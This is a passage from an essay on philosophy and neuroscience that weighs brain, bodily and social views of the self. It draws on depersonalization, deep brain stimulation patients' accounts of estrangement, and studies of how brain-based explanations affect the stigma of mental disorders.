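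This explanation fits the bodily view's distinction between living through a body and looking at it. Merleau-Ponty and Fuchs would expect someone who can only look at their body to find it strange. Metzinger would also expect depersonalization, because he thinks the sense of self depends on people not noticing that the brain's model is a model. Each side can explain the other's evidence. Defenders of the bodily view can accept that magnetic stimulation helps, since the brain is part of the body. Defenders of the brain view can say that the split between self and body occurs within the brain's model.

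Researchers could test the two explanations of the disorder against each other by measuring how well patients sense their heartbeats and movements during an episode, while their hearts are racing. If Saini and colleagues are right, patients should lose track of their heartbeats as the episode begins, whereas if Ciaunica is right, they should notice the sensations of their own movements more than usual. Michal's patients were sitting calmly, with an average heart rate of 76 beats per minute, so their normal scores do not rule out either explanation.

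The high rates of depersonalization among people whom others have abused show at most that other people can cause the disorder, not that they are part of the self, though a defender of the social view might cite these rates as evidence. A broken arm is likewise a bodily injury even when another person caused it. In the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the rates ranged from 25 to 54 per cent. The highest figure comes from an Israeli study of 80 women who had suffered domestic violence. That study also found the disorder in almost 10 per cent of its comparison group, about ten times the usual rate, so its method may have counted too many people.

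### Feeling different after brain surgery

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device sends current through them. Doctors use it to relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease and, in trials, to treat depression and other psychiatric disorders. It changes the activity of a small part of the brain and leaves the rest of the body and the patient's family as they were, so it might seem an ideal test of the brain view.

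For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease one to six years after surgery. The interviews averaged about 45 minutes and covered how the patients had felt about their illness, whether they had changed, and what their relatives thought. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme.

Four patients had not felt that Parkinson's intruded on their lives, and none of them felt estranged from themselves after surgery. Of the 13 who had felt this intrusion, eight reported some estrangement, and the other five gave answers too unclear to classify. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the more alienated patients had felt by their illness, the more estranged they felt after treatment. The numbers are too small to support this firmly. Even if the patients' earlier attitudes made no difference, all four would fall outside the estranged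 group by chance about one time in nineteen. The patients also described their earlier attitudes from memory.

One woman, who had the surgery at 52, developed mania and attempted suicide. She accepted that she was who she was now, but said this was "not the me that went into the surgery". Gilbert and colleagues call this deteriorative estrangement, because she felt she had lost control of herself. They found more cases of what they call restorative estrangement, in which treatment gives patients back abilities they had lost but leaves them feeling unlike themselves in other ways. Another woman felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table and ruptured a disc in her back. A man who said the treatment had restored him could not stop the bouts of emotion that came with it.

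After doctors turned up the current, a third woman set out on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she recalled. This can't be literally true, because the person who knew it was the person walking. She seems to have meant that the urge to walk was foreign to her, in the way Frankfurt finds some of his own desires foreign. The brain view does not explain why the urge felt foreign, since it arose in her brain just as her ordinary desires do. Perhaps it seemed so because she knew about the current, or because it fitted so badly with the rest of her life.

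Gilbert and colleagues found little support for the idea that patients feel less estranged if they think of the device as part of themselves. Many patients hardly noticed the device, and one said "I charged myself up this morning", but several of these patients had still felt estranged at times.

Other studies have found few patients who feel alienated from the device itself. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) found none among people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also describes a study by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues in which three of 29 Parkinson's patients had difficulty accepting the device in their bodies. One of the three got over this by making a work of art from her chest X-ray. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), one patient happily called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

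### How much does the stimulation change?

In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes people's personality or identity. Few studies had investigated this directly, and much of the evidence came from single cases, though many writers on ethics assumed that stimulation did cause such changes. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) accept that writers should match their claims to the evidence. But they doubt that the trials the review calls for could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes, and they think it matters more whether the changes are morally important, whatever their cause.

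A study that starts before surgery can avoid relying on patients' memories of what they were like before it. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) is based on interviews with patients and their caregivers before and after treatment. Before surgery, one patient said that depression had affected "my ability to be a person", and a caregiver described a woman who had once been fiery and independent but no longer made decisions. Researchers who met these patients only after surgery might have blamed the electrodes for losses that the illness had caused.

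In *I Am Who I Am* (2011), Françoise Baylis argues that identity is relational, consisting of changing stories that people tell about themselves and that others help to shape. She concludes that the claim that deep brain stimulation threatens identity is false, misdirected or trivially true. It is false if it assumes that identities normally stay fixed. It is misdirected because the greater threat comes from other people's prejudice against those with disabilities. It is trivially true if it means only that a dramatic event can disrupt someone's life story, since a divorce can do that too.

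The case of the woman who developed mania shows why other people's responses matter. Her children told her that they did not recognise her, and her family said they grieved for the person she had been. On a relational reading, losing her place in the family is part of how she has changed, along with losing her self-control. But she seemed like a different person to her children because she had become impulsive and kept changing her mind, so their response did not start the change. Baylis's argument also doesn't make the mania less serious, because even if identities always change, some changes can still be disasters.

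*Losing Meaning* reports that some patients say they have not changed, or are their old selves again, although their families think they have changed. A family may have grown used to a quiet, ill man and find his recovery hard to live with, or he may be too elated to notice how he is behaving. Neither the patient nor the family is always right, which is a problem for any theory that makes someone's identity depend entirely on one person's story.

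The brain view predicts that stimulating the brain electrically can change what someone wants and how they feel about themselves. The bodily view predicts this too, since a living body uses its brain to regulate its moods and movements. The social view does not predict these changes, but its defenders can accept them and add that other people help determine what the changes mean for the patient.

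Researchers could test that addition by varying the current without telling patients or relatives when, and by offering half of the families help in adjusting to the patient's new behaviour. If two patients became equally impulsive but the one whose family had help felt less estranged, relationships would be part of the explanation. Keeping the changes secret would be difficult, because Parkinson's patients usually notice when a tremor returns. Even that result would show only that other people influence estrangement, which defenders of the brain view already accept.

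### Telling people that their brains are disordered

Critics who say that the brain view alienates people need evidence about how people respond to it. The closest experiments are about mental disorders. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone with a condition such as depression, and the researchers give some of them a biological explanation of it. All the participants then answer questions about that person.

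Kvaale and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of how genetic and other biological explanations of psychological problems affect stigma. According to *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?*, they found that these explanations reduced blame but made people more pessimistic about recovery and more likely to think that people with such problems were dangerous. The studies included members of the public, professionals and people who had psychological problems themselves.

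In *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, Loughman and Haslam (2018) combined 26 studies to test whether explanations that mention only the brain do less harm than genetic ones, which are more likely to suggest that a person has a fixed inner nature. In the experiments, brain-based explanations also increased pessimism, perceived danger and the wish to keep away from the person, and they did not reduce blame.

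These results give limited support to the critics, who claim that the brain view estranges people from themselves. The results show only that brain-based explanations can make people keep their distance from someone else. The participants also read that a disorder was in the brain, not that everyone is a brain. Someone who believed that all their own thoughts, healthy or not, were brain activity would have no special reason to fear a person whose disorder was in the brain. The pessimism might come from thinking that brains cannot change, a belief that defenders of the brain view do not hold.

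The social view predicts that if a woman with schizophrenia learns that her illness is in her brain and her neighbours start to avoid her, she may come to see herself as someone to avoid, because her relations with other people have changed. But defenders of the brain and bodily views also accept that rejection affects how people see themselves.

A more direct test would randomly assign people with depression to receive true information about it that stresses either the brain, bodily habits such as sleep, or relationships and life events. Months later, researchers could ask whether the participants felt that their moods, bodies and decisions were their own. If those told about the brain felt more estranged than the others, the critics would have evidence for their causal claim. If they felt relieved instead, they would resemble the patients Bassiri mentions.

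### "My brain" and "me"

The public does not seem to have settled on or rejected the view that the self is the brain. Fernandez-Duque and Schwartz (2016), in *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain*, found that Americans readily accept that the brain contributes to the most central part of the self. They also found a tension in people's beliefs, since people thought this part mattered most morally but was the hardest to change by willpower. Fernandez-Duque and Schwartz describe the public's view of self, brain and responsibility as unsettled.

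*Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* reports that people who read expert testimony about an impulsive offender's brain were more likely to say that the offence came from his conscious mind and a "genuine desire". The researchers had thought people might instead treat the brain as something that acts without the person's consent. They suggest that people took a fact about his brain as a fact about what he was really like.

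*No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy on Moral Behavior* (2018) cites earlier research suggesting that people distinguish between the brain and the mind. The study's hypothesis was that brain-based explanations would weaken people's belief in free will and their reasons for acting morally. But neural and psychological explanations did not differ in their effects on participants' behavior.

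People can easily think of the brain both as separate from themselves and as part of themselves. A man may complain that his brain won't let him sleep, and the next morning say proudly that he has a good brain for figures. Patients with mental disorders may be similarly flexible. According to *Comparison of the Effects of a Genetic, a Mild Encephalitis* (2021), the public still most often blames mental disorders on stress and other social causes. *The social life of the brain* (2013) describes neuroscience spreading into fields such as education and mental health, but also cases in which people resisted it or took little interest.

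This way of talking is not good evidence about what "I" refers to, since people also say the sun rises even though the Earth is what moves. It matters more to Taylor and Gabriel, who think people are partly what they take themselves to be. If they are right, a society that fully adopted the brain view would contain somewhat different selves. Defenders of the brain and bodily views would say only people's sense of self had changed.

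Researchers could test whether, and how much, the idea changes people by following students who take a neuroscience course and similar students who do not. They could record how the students deal with a quarrel or a bad mood, as well as what they say about the brain. A student who learned to say "my amygdala was overactive" but still apologised to her flatmate would have picked up a new phrase while still believing that she herself had lost her temper.
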